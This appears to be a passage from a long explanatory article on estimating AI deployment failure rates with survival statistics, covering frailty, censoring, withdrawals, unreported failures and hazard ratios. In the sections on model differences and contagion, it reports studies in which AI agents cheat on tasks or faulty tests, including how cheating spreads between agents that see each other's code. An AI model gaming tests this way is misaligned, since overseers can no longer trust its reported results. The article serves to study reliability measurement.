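Both estimates could still be too high. One fault may lead to several recalls, and a first recall may prompt regulators to look more closely at the same product. Older products have also had more time to be recalled. The estimates compare whole products, so they don't show whether one hospital's copy of a product is riskier than another's.

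### Differences between models

Zoox's cars disengaged seven times as often per mile as Waymo's. An analyst who pooled all 482 cars without recording the company would find a frailty variance of about 0.7 from the differences between company averages alone, even though the variance within each company is close to zero. Frailty covers only the differences that the record leaves out, so adding one column to the record can remove most of it. (The companies also tested in different places, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of their software.)

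AI models differ even more on some tests. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often.

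These percentages come from test scenarios and are not failure rates in everyday use, but they show how much frailty could differ among systems recorded only as "AI assistant". They also cast doubt on the assumption that frailty is fixed for life. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a customer who switched to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash could see a large, immediate drop in risk without any selection.

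A single frailty value may not describe a model in all settings. In one of Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra cheated in 17% of cases and its older gpt-4.1 in 9% when the team record contained no accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated more often, in 86% of cases against 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. A frailty that multiplies the hazard can't produce this reversal, because the model with the higher frailty would be riskier in both settings. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of its 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

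### Copies that fail together

The gamma-Gompertz model also assumes that units fail independently, given their frailties. Copies of one AI model often won't, because they share its faults and receive the same updates. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each fail 10% of the time, both will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they share all their faults.

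Dependence between observations makes a record less informative than its size suggests. Waymo's counts are overdispersed, possibly because of software releases, changes in the fleet or different routes, and allowing for this raised the standard error of the slope from 0.011 to 0.016. The number of software versions can matter more than the number of cars, because a thousand deployments that all received the same three updates provide only three observations of what an update does.

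A shared fault can also speed up selection. In the example with monthly risks of 2% and 10%, suppose a bad update on the first day permanently knocks out a tenth of the low-risk deployments and half of the high-risk ones. The vendor withdraws the update that evening. The failure rate among the remaining 700 deployments is then 4.9% a month instead of 6.0%. Customers might think the vendor has improved the software, although it has only restored the old version.

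Errors can spread within a single system as well. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, use simulations to study how a poor camera image can make a self-driving car misdetect an object and then misjudge its position. A log would show three errors, even though the poor image led to the other two.

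Agents that read each other's work can spread failures even if their model never changes. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when those 64 agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

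None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, but an analyst who saw only the totals could fit a hazard that grows by 40% per round and conclude that the agents were deteriorating. The failures could also be mistaken for frailty, because they formed clusters that look like groups of unusually risky agents. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others.

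An operator can tell contagion from frailty by randomly assigning which agents see each other's work. If failures then occur along the assigned links, they are spreading between agents. If the same agents keep failing regardless of which agents they are linked to, the agents themselves differ in frailty.

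## Which deployments are missing from the record, and how can the rate be corrected?

Before correcting a failure rate, an evaluator has to decide what the rate is for. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, half with a monthly risk of 2% and half with 10%, about 22 of the 534 that survive the first year fail in the following month. An operator who wants to predict the number of failures next month should use this survivor rate, 22/534 or 4.1%, without correction.

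Someone about to install a new deployment needs a different figure, because the new deployment could belong to either half. Its risk is 6.0% in the first month and 46.6% over the first year. To find out whether deployments have become safer, an evaluator has to compare the same deployments at two dates, which in the example would show no change.

Even for the present fleet, the survivor rate is accurate only in the short run. Applying 4.1% a month to the 534 deployments for a year predicts 211 failures. Only 186 will occur, because the riskiest deployments keep dropping out.

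### Records that begin late

Suppose the operator starts a failure log only when these deployments are a year old, and the first month of the log shows a rate of 4.1%. An evaluator who mistakes the start of the log for the start of use will conclude that a new deployment has a 4.1% risk, when the risk is 6%.

Left truncation, the omission of deployments that failed before recording began, can bias the estimated failure rate in either direction. In the gamma-Gompertz example, the population hazard rises from 1% a month at installation to 3% after a year, so applying the later rate to a new deployment would overstate its risk.

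Most logs contain deployments of different ages. Suppose a vendor installs 1,000 deployments every January, always with the same mix of risks, and begins its log in January 2026. The log opens with 1,000 new deployments, 534 that are a year old and 348 that are two years old. If the evaluator measures every deployment's age from the first day of the log, the first-month failure rate is 92/1,881, or 4.9%.

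Measuring age from installation, but counting every deployment as at risk from that day, is worse, because the older deployments then seem to have survived months in which the log couldn't have recorded their failure. The first-month rate comes out at 60/1,881, or 3.2%, and 75% of deployments appear to survive their first year, when only 53% do.

The rate can be corrected by adding each deployment to the risk set at the age it had when the log began. The correct rates are then 60/1,000 in the first month of use, 22/534 in the 13th and 10/348 in the 25th. After a year of logging, the three groups together cover the first three years of use. Multiplying their yearly survival shares (53%, 65% and 73%) gives the correct three-year survival, 25%. This assumes that the three groups were alike when new. It would be wrong if, for example, the vendor's 2024 customers were unusually careless, because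 the curve joins their third year of use to other customers' first.

No adjustment can fill in ages the log never covers. If the youngest deployment in the log is a year old, the evaluator can estimate the rate from month 12 on but not the number of earlier failures. Sales records help a little. If the vendor sold 1,000 deployments and 534 were running when the log began, losses averaged 5.1% a month, though some of these losses may be cancellations rather than failures. Extending a fitted curve backwards is riskier. A model with constant individual risks and gamma frailty, fitted to the rates at 12 and 24 months, gives about 7% for the first month instead of 6%.

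### Withdrawals before a failure

Operators also withdraw AI systems that haven't failed yet. Suppose that on the first day an operator sees signs of trouble and withdraws half of the high-risk deployments, which fail at a rate of 10% a month. That leaves 500 low-risk deployments, 10 of which fail in the first month, and 250 high-risk ones, 25 of which fail. The naive rate is 35/750, or 4.7%. This rate is right for deployments that have passed the same screening, but too low for a new, unscreened one.

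The usual correction weights each remaining deployment by the inverse of its probability of remaining. Half of the high-risk deployments remain, so each counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar deployment that the operator withdrew. Each low-risk deployment counts once. The weighted number of failures is 10 + 2 × 25 = 60, the weighted number of deployments is 500 + 2 × 250 = 1,000, and the rate is 6% again.

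If withdrawals continue, the weights have to grow. When an operator withdraws 5% of one type of deployment every month, a deployment of that type has a 54% chance of not being withdrawn within a year, so each one still running at month 12 should count 1.85 times. Weighting corrects for withdrawals but not for failures, so at month 12 it would give 4.1%, the failure rate among survivors if the operator had withdrawn nothing.

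The method works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the withdrawals and the risk. Suppose the operator decided which deployments to withdraw using staff impressions that nobody wrote down. The evaluator sees only that 250 of 1,000 deployments were withdrawn, gives each of the others a weight of 4/3 and gets 4.7% again.

With an incomplete record, an evaluator can correct the rate only partly. Suppose 80% of the high-risk deployments and 20% of the low-risk ones had drawn complaints from users. If the evaluator used only complaints to estimate the chance that a deployment remained, the corrected rate would be 5.1%.

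Weighting also works only if some high-risk deployments remain. If the operator had withdrawn 95% of the high-risk half, each of the remaining 25 would count as 20, and one more failure among them would raise the estimate by two percentage points. If the operator had withdrawn the entire high-risk half, weighting would give 2%, which is the rate for the low-risk half alone.

When the reasons for withdrawal are unknown, an evaluator can still calculate bounds on the rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying two existing methods to AI incident data. One is the economist Charles Manski's bounds, and the other is the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's analysis of how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change a result.

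In the example, the first-month rate would have been 3.5% if none of the 250 withdrawn deployments had gone on to fail in that month, and 28.5% if all of them had. That range is too wide to be useful, but a modest assumption narrows it a lot. If the withdrawn deployments were between one and three times as risky as those that stayed, the rate lies between 4.7% and 7.0%. (The true ratio in the example is 2.1.)

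### Why do companies withdraw AI systems?

Published figures on withdrawals vary widely. Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, describes a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. *AI Rollback* (2026) covers research by CambrianEdge.ai in which only 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives, and the reasons were quality failures and problems with adoption.

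The Gartner figure is a share of projects, while the other two are shares of organisations. None of them is a withdrawal rate for running deployments, and Gartner described most of the projects in its forecast as early experiments.

To correct a failure rate, it matters more why deployments were withdrawn than how many were. Withdrawals caused by a budget cut unrelated to the deployment's risk are ordinary censoring and cause no bias. But "rising costs" may include the cost of correcting the system's mistakes, in which case the withdrawn deployments were riskier than average.

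Withdrawing deployments for lack of value can bias the rate upwards. An industry source quoted by ITPro expects that deployments without tangible value "will be difficult to sustain". Some may have little value because few people use them, and an assistant that handles few requests has few chances to fail. If the operator in the example had withdrawn half of the 2% deployments for this reason, the naive rate would have been 55/750, or 7.3%.

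Many AI systems fall between clear success and clear failure. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 782 IT infrastructure managers reported that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. For the other half or so, the decision to withdraw could depend on many factors.

The most detailed figures concern AI agents that communicate with customers. Sinch, which sells communications software, reports in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of companies that had deployed such an agent had since rolled one back or shut one down. Its survey covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*).

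The 74% is a share of companies, not of agents. If every company had run 20 agents, a 6.5% chance of rollback per agent would have been enough to produce that figure. Rollbacks also aren't always permanent. CX Dive quotes a Gartner analyst who regards them as part of testing and learning. An agent that returns after a repair has only paused, so it should leave the risk set when it is rolled back and re-enter when it returns.

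Among companies that called their guardrails fully mature, the share with a rollback was higher, at 81%. Sinch thinks the most likely reason is that these companies notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but they may also have more agents or have run them for longer. With the same risk per agent, 23% more exposure would raise the share from 74% to 81%. In financial services, at least, Sinch found that the companies with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along with deployment.

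About 17% of the companies, or nearly a quarter of those that had a rollback, gave "lack of auditability" as the reason. If these companies can't reconstruct what went wrong, an evaluator has little data for calculating weights.

### Replacements, retired models and new versions

Customers also replace deployments that work well, for example with a newer product. Statisticians call this a competing event, because a replaced deployment can no longer fail. Suppose customers replace 5% of the running deployments at the end of each month, regardless of their risk of failure. The estimated share that fails in the first year then depends on how the evaluator treats the replacements.

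| Treatment of replaced deployments | Share failing in the first year | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not having failed | 37.6% | An operator who expects replacements to continue |
| Treat them as censored | 46.6% | A customer who plans to keep the deployment |
| Leave them out | 56.6% | Nobody |

The Kaplan-Meier estimator gives the middle figure. If customers replace risky deployments sooner than safe ones, the evaluator needs the same weights as for withdrawals.

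When a vendor retires a model, observation of every deployment running on it ends on the same day. This doesn't bias the failure rate for that model. But if the vendor retires its worst models first, only deployments on better models last long, and a rate pooled over all models will fall with age. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating the failure rate separately for each model.

Updates create a different problem when each version gets a new log entry. Suppose the vendor updates all 534 surviving deployments at month 12. The new version has a failure rate of 4.1% in its first month, compared with 6.0% for the old version in its first month. The new version looks almost a third safer even if the update changed nothing.

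A vendor could also make the opposite error by giving a new version only to new customers and comparing it with three-year-old installations of the old version, which fail at 2.4%. An update that halved every deployment's risk would then look harmful, because the new installations would still fail at 3.0%.

To prevent both errors, evaluators should keep one identifier for each deployment through all updates and compare versions at the same age. An even better method is to update a random half of the running deployments and compare the two halves over the next few weeks, before selection changes their makeup. Pan and colleagues also want engineers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

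### Users who keep the hard tasks for themselves

The failure rate can also fall because people use a system differently. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, and an office sends it 500 of each every month. Its failure rate is 10.5%. A year later, the staff do most of the hard tasks themselves and send 500 easy requests but only 100 hard ones. The rate is now 4.2%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

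If the log includes the difficulty of each request, the evaluator can apply the current failure rates to the original mix of requests. Half of 1% plus half of 20% gives 10.5% again. This is called standardisation, and it breaks down when users also choose within a category. If the staff hold back the very hardest requests and the assistant fails on only 12% of the remaining hard ones, the standardised rate is 6.5%. (Benchmark designers cause a related distortion when they drop tasks that every model solves.)

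Users who come to trust an assistant may give it harder requests, so its failure rate can rise even while it is improving.

METR (2026) ran into this kind of selection in a study of how much time AI saves software developers. The study began in August 2025 and has data on 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part for the same reason.

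METR randomised the tasks only after developers had chosen which ones to submit. The comparison between tasks with and without AI can therefore be fair for the submitted tasks, but these leave out much of the work on which developers expect AI to help most. Even the comparison of submitted tasks had a problem, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which METR had ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

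With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025, when tasks took 19% longer with AI.

A later analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for differences between tasks and developers and gets a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in the raw data. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, to see how much selection could matter, and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess.

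METR is considering new study designs, such as giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose, running shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option makes it harder for developers to avoid particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. An operator of a deployed assistant can use fixed tasks more easily, by sending every deployment the same test requests each month. Users' choices then can't affect the trend, though the test requests may not resemble users' real work.

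Companies may also be narrowing the work they give to AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, compares two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A drop this large within a month may partly reflect different respondents. But if companies do take this work away from agents, failures in live systems will become rarer even if the agents are no more reliable.

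### Failures that nobody reports

A log can include every deployment and still miss many failures. In the personal assistant that Wu followed, a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures. The automatic checks were sometimes broken. For months, 67 of them ran an empty command and passed every time. In another case, the operating system blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the empty result was recorded as normal. Wu's collection includes only failures that someone eventually found, so any that are still silent are missing from it.

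Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public AI incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is not a sound basis for scaling up a failure count. Public incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so the silent share of all failures could be much higher. But Bajaj's scheme also counts some types of failure as silent however they came to light, which pushes the figure up.

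A study by the standards body BSI found that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*).

An evaluator who knows what share of failures the log captures can correct the logged failure rate by dividing it by that share. Suppose the log records 22 failures among 1,000 deployments in a month, a rate of 2.2%. If it captures half of all failures, the true rate is 4.4%. More often the evaluator knows only a minimum for that share. If the log captures at least half of all failures, the true rate is between 2.2% and 4.4%.

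The same reasoning applies to trends. Suppose the recorded rate falls from 4% to 2% over a year, and the log always captures at least half of the failures. The true rate was between 4% and 8% at the start and between 2% and 4% at the end. It can't have risen, but it may have stayed at 4%.

A random audit can replace such guesses with data. The evaluator picks 100 of the 978 deployments with no recorded failure at random and has someone examine their output for that month. If 3 of them had failed, then about 29 of the 978 probably failed too, which raises the estimated rate from 2.2% to 5.1%. Because the audit is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 2.8% to 10.5%. Even if none of the 100 had failed, up to about 3% of the 978 could have, so the true rate could still be as high as 5.1%.

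Comparing the failures found by two separate methods also gives an estimate. Suppose users report 40 failures and an automatic monitor flags 30, with 12 on both lists. The monitor has caught 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all failures, there were 100 in total, and 42 of them are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but obvious failures are likely to appear on both and subtle ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case of Wu's incidents, all of them had passed the automatic checks, so the overlap would be zero and the formula would give no answer.

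Failures in Wu's system could stay hidden for up to 60 days, so an evaluator of a similar system should either leave the last two months out of any trend or divide their failure counts by the share of failures normally found within the time elapsed.

### What should an evaluator record?

Pan and colleagues want each failure record to include the system's version, the amount of use, the severity and the repair. For AI agents, they suggest measuring use in task-hours or tool calls, much as car use is measured in miles. Wu would also record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. These details describe failures, but the corrections above also require information about deployments that didn't fail.

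| What to record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Every deployment, including those without failures, under one lasting identifier | Knowing how many deployments could have failed |
| Dates of installation, and of the start, pauses and end of observation | Adjusting for late entry and censoring |
| Reason for leaving, and earlier complaints or minor errors | Weighting for withdrawals, and handling replacements |
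| Monthly use, by type and difficulty of task | Adjusting for traffic and task choice |
| Each change of model, prompt or tool, with its date | Comparing versions at the same age |
| For each failure: start, discovery, finder, severity and repair | Estimating delays and recurrent failures |
| Results of random audits | Bounding the number of unreported failures |

An operator who can't keep such a record for every deployment can keep it for a random sample of new ones. If the operator followed 300 deployments for a year and lost track of none, the 95% interval for the first-year risk in the example would be about 41% to 52%. Such a sample is far more useful than a log of 10,000 deployments from which an unknown number have disappeared for unknown reasons.

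The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring some of this information. According to Standard Intelligence's summary of Article 72, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. "Relevant data" could cover everything in the table, but the summary doesn't mention a count of deployments or the reasons for withdrawals, so a provider might comply without recording either.

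Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Standard Intelligence, these are malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or downtime, as the law firm Hunton explains, but it is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. An assistant that often quotes the wrong refund policy would therefore probably never appear in these reports.

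Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a broader duty, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, because their incident reports must include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. That would reveal some failures that caused no harm, but only those that seem connected to a serious incident. An authority that receives three reports about each of two systems can't tell which is riskier without knowing how many deployments each has and how much people use them.

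Most of these rules have also yet to take effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. If a provider waits until December 2027 to start its log, a deployment installed in 2025 will enter the record at age two or more, and those installed at the same time that failed before logging began won't enter it at all.

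In the United States, the main general guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A new NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, adds a four-stage method for setting an evaluation's objectives, designing it, taking measurements and questioning the evidence. Both could help a company organise its monitoring, but as Pan and colleagues present them, neither specifies which facts to log about every deployment.

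California's rules for self-driving test cars come closer to the minimum record, because the available data include miles driven as well as disengagements. Without the mileage, Waymo would have looked like the least reliable of the four companies, even though it had the lowest disengagement rate per mile.

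## How risky is one deployment that has survived so far?

Two offices have run the same AI assistant for three years. One has had no failures and the other has had one. With the same use, an assistant with frailty 1 would have failed three times on average. Both records are better than that, but either could be due to luck.

### Updating one deployment's frailty

Before we observe an assistant's record, its frailty z has a gamma density proportional to z^(k−1)·exp(−kz), where k = 1/σ². Suppose an assistant can fail more than once and a failure doesn't change its later hazard. Let N be the number of failures so far and H the cumulative hazard at frailty 1, which is also the expected number of failures for an assistant with frailty 1. For an assistant with frailty z, the probability of its record is proportional to z^N·exp(−zH), because each failure contributes a factor of z and the time without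 failures contributes exp(−zH).

Multiplying this by the starting density gives z^(k+N−1)·exp(−(k+H)z), which is another gamma density. Its mean is

expected frailty = (1/σ² + N)/(1/σ² + H).

With σ² = 0.5 and H = 3, the assistant with no failures has an expected frailty of 2/5, or 0.4, and the one with a single failure has 3/5, or 0.6. The starting distribution has the same effect as an earlier record of 1/σ² failures in a period when 1/σ² were expected. An assistant's own record therefore matters less when the frailty variance is small, as the table shows for H = 3.

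| Frailty variance | No failures | One failure | Three failures | Six failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.86 |

If N is 0, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + σ²H), which is the average frailty of survivors. The formula therefore also works for a running deployment whose first failure would end it.

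The assistant's expected frailty is 0.4, but with σ² = 0.5 there is a 90% chance that its true frailty lies between 0.07 and 0.95, and a 4% chance that it is riskier than the average new assistant. If the hazard at frailty 1 stays at one failure a year, the assistant has a 69% chance of getting through the next year without a failure, compared with 58% for the assistant that has failed once and 44% for a new one.

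A deployment with low frailty can also be at high risk, because its hazard is its frailty multiplied by the hazard at its current age for a deployment of frailty 1. In the gamma-Gompertz example (a = 0.01, b = 0.1, σ² = 0.5), the cumulative hazard H at frailty 1 reaches 3 after about 34 months. The monthly hazard at frailty 1 is then 0.31, so a survivor with an expected frailty of 0.4 has a monthly hazard of 0.124. The survivor is probably sturdier than average, but its hazard is about twelve times that of a new deployment, which is 0.010 a month.

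H has to reflect how much the deployment was used. If the office with no failures used its assistant a tenth as much as a typical office, H is 0.3 instead of 3, and the expected frailty is 0.87. For self-driving cars, H is adjusted for mileage. With the frailty variance of 0.0001 that Hong and colleagues estimated for Waymo, a car with six disengagements where two were expected would have an expected frailty of 1.0004, so its own record would barely change its estimated frailty. If the true variance were 0.1, the expected frailty would be 1.33.

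### Was it always safe, or did running make it safer?

A deployment's long survival is evidence that it was low-risk from the start. People may also trust it because they believe that running made it safer, for example because staff learned which requests to avoid. The formula for expected frailty supports only the first reason, because it treats frailty as fixed and lowers the estimate of it as the deployment survives. Learning would have to be modeled as a baseline hazard that falls with age. If failures are recurrent, an evaluator can check for such a fall within each deployment's own history, as Proschan did for aircraft.

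An update can undermine both reasons. Hartemink and colleagues call it a strong assumption that frailty stays fixed for life, and mention models in which it changes. Suppose an update leaves frailty unchanged in a random half of deployments and gives the others a new value from the original distribution, which has a mean of 1. A deployment's expected frailty then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If the deployment was safe because staff had learned to work around its faults, the update may introduce faults they don't know yet. Reinstalling the same version should preserve the evidence from survival, but it can erase improvements such as instructions that staff added over time.

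A change of use can make a long record almost irrelevant. If an assistant has only summarised meetings for three years, its cumulative hazard for contracts is still zero when the office first asks it to draft one. The old record helps only if assistants that are bad at summaries also tend to be bad at contracts. The staff's experience of checking summaries may not help them spot a wrong clause either.

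When a vendor copies a successful assistant to a new customer, the copy's risk depends on where the original's low frailty came from. The copy keeps the expected frailty of 0.4 if the assistant's settings were the source, but starts at 1 if the source was the first customer's tidy files or experienced staff. The vendor could test this by installing copies of several long-running assistants at randomly chosen new customers and standard installations at others.

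### How selection hides the effect of a fix

Suppose a vendor gives a fix to a random half of new deployments. The fix multiplies every individual hazard by R, and failures are terminal. If h is the hazard at frailty 1 without the fix, the population hazard is h/(1 + σ²H) without the fix and R·h/(1 + Rσ²H) with it. The hazard ratio between the two groups of survivors, which the web-access example gave for R = 2, is therefore

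R(1 + σ²H)/(1 + Rσ²H).

When σ² = 1 and H = 2, a fix that halves every hazard gives a ratio of 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. The fix seems to have lost half of its benefit, although it still halves each deployment's risk. This happens because the fix keeps frail deployments running, so the survivors' average frailty is 1/2 with the fix and 1/3 without it. Vaupel and Missov credit Manton and Stallard (1981) with the result that such a ratio approaches 1 over time. Under gamma frailty with the same variance in both groups, the ratio never exceeds 1, so a fix that seems harmful needs another explanation, such as the filter in the earlier example that helped only high-risk deployments.

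The ratio can change differently over time if frailty isn't gamma-distributed. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary trial in which half of the patients have five times the hazard of the others, and the treatment halves everyone's hazard. The ratio starts at 0.5, rises, and returns to 0.5 once nearly all of the high-risk patients have died. The same happens to deployments with monthly risks of 2% and 10% if a fix halves both risks.

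| After | Hazard ratio | Running without fix, of 1,000 | Running with fix, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 534 | 713 |
| 24 months | 0.71 | 348 | 539 |
| 36 months | 0.74 | 253 | 427 |
| 60 months | 0.64 | 150 | 297 |
| 120 months | 0.51 | 44 | 151 |

Someone who looked only at the hazard ratio might conclude that the fix wears off for three years and then recovers.

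### The dispute over hazard ratios

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán brought this problem to wide attention in a 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. It discusses a hormone therapy trial in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Taken literally, these ratios mean that the therapy was harmful at first and protective later. Hernán argued that it could have been harmful throughout, and that the ratio could still have fallen because the therapy would have removed susceptible women from the treated group faster.

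Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, showed that a hazard ratio of 1 can hide a continuing benefit. They simulated 20,000 people, 80% of whom had six times the hazard of the rest. Among people with the same frailty, the hazard ratio stayed between 0.33 and 0.80 throughout, but the estimated ratio was 0.51 up to time 4 and 1.03 afterwards, as if the treatment had stopped working. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized*, showed that a given observed ratio can arise from any true ratio if nothing limits how individuals differ.

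Later replies examine how large the distortion is in practice. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) point out that the trial's late ratio of 0.70 had a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.14, so the therapy's apparent protection may have been due to chance. In their simulations, a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by five in half the participants weakened the estimated effect by 18% on a logarithmic scale. A harmful treatment seemed protective in some years only when the hidden factor multiplied the hazard by 20 or more. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, even a tenfold factor never weakened a yearly estimate by more than 18%. They also cite a review of 27 large trials that found no systematic weakening.

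When AI systems rarely fail, the hazard ratio among survivors stays close to the ratio for each individual system, unless the systems differ enormously. About 8% of the AI medical devices in Lee and colleagues' data had a recall within five years. If a fix halved every device's hazard and σ² were 0.5, the hazard among surviving devices at five years would be 0.51 times what it would be without the fix. If each device's hazard is constant, the timing of those recalls fits a σ² of 23, which would give a ratio of 0.88.

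Researchers also disagree about whether a hazard ratio describes an effect at all. *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (2023) argues that it has a causal meaning. Bartlett and colleagues agree that it does for whole populations. In a randomised trial, they say, the ratio shows how the failure rate among survivors would differ if everyone received the treatment. But they warn against treating it as the factor by which one person's hazard changes. A vendor can therefore use the 0.75 to compare next month's failure rates in two surviving fleets, but shouldn't tell a customer that the fix cuts their own risk by only a quarter.

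### Comparing survival at fixed times

An evaluator should compare the shares of deployments still running with and without the fix at fixed times after random assignment, such as 6, 12 and 24 months, and should choose these times before seeing the results. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, also prefer such comparisons to hazard ratios. In the example with σ² = 1 and H = 2, 50% of the deployments with the fix are still running, compared with 33.3% of those without it, so the fix has saved 167 deployments per 1,000.

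The difference depends on the chosen date and on how risky the deployments are. In an example by Dumas and Stensrud, a treatment halves the hazard in two groups of patients but raises five-year survival by 5.8 percentage points in the low-risk group and 14.9 points in the high-risk group. A vendor with too few engineers to fix every deployment at once should start with the risky ones.

If deployments can fail repeatedly and all stay in use, the evaluator can compare the average number of failures per deployment. A fix that halves every hazard then halves this number at every date. Selection affects the comparison again if the analysis uses gap time, which restarts the clock after each failure. *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* warns that ignoring differences between patients when analyzing recurrent events can lead researchers to underestimate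 a treatment's effect.

None of these comparisons shows whether a fix still works in its third year. To answer that kind of question, Martinussen and colleagues suggest randomly switching some treated patients to the control treatment at a set time. A vendor could switch the fix off in a random half of the surviving deployments that have it. Both halves would have the same average frailty on that day, so if the fix still halves every hazard, the half without it would at first fail twice as often.

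### Fitting the model to a deployment log

The evaluator has to estimate σ² and the baseline hazard from the log. A shared frailty model does this by assigning one frailty value to all failures of the same deployment. The log needs a new row whenever a deployment fails, changes version or is no longer observed.

| Deployment | Customer | Version | From day | To day | Requests | Failure at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
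| 17 | A | 3 | 0 | 120 | 9,000 | Yes |
| 17 | A | 3 | 120 | 200 | 6,500 | No |
| 17 | A | 4 | 200 | 365 | 14,000 | No |
| 18 | B | 3 | 400 | 610 | 11,000 | Yes |

Deployment 18 was already 400 days old when its record began. If failures are terminal, the model has to account for late entrants like this one being less frail than average.

For a deployment with N failures, the likelihood is the product of the baseline hazards at the times of those failures, multiplied by

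k^k · k(k + 1)…(k + N − 1)/(k + H)^(k+N),

where k = 1/σ² and H again reflects the deployment's actual use. (With no failures, this reduces to (k/(k + H))^k, the surviving share.) The expression comes from averaging z^N·exp(−zH) over the gamma distribution. The software multiplies the likelihoods of all deployments and searches for the baseline hazard and σ² that make the product largest.

*frailtyEM* (Balan and Putter, 2019) is a free R package for this that uses the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. With gamma frailty, the first step calculates each deployment's expected frailty as (1/σ² + N)/(1/σ² + H), and the second re-estimates the baseline hazard as if those frailties were known. The package accepts recurrent failures in total time or gap time, and their paper also covers groups of units with late entry.

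An evaluator can check the estimated frailty variance, σ², by hand if all deployments have had similar use. Suppose they average three failures each. If all are equally prone to failure, the variance of the failure counts should be about 3, and 5% should have no failures. If σ² = 0.5, the variance should be 3 + 0.5 × 3², or 7.5, and 16% should have none. Logging one fault three times also raises the variance, so the evaluator should first merge entries with the same cause.

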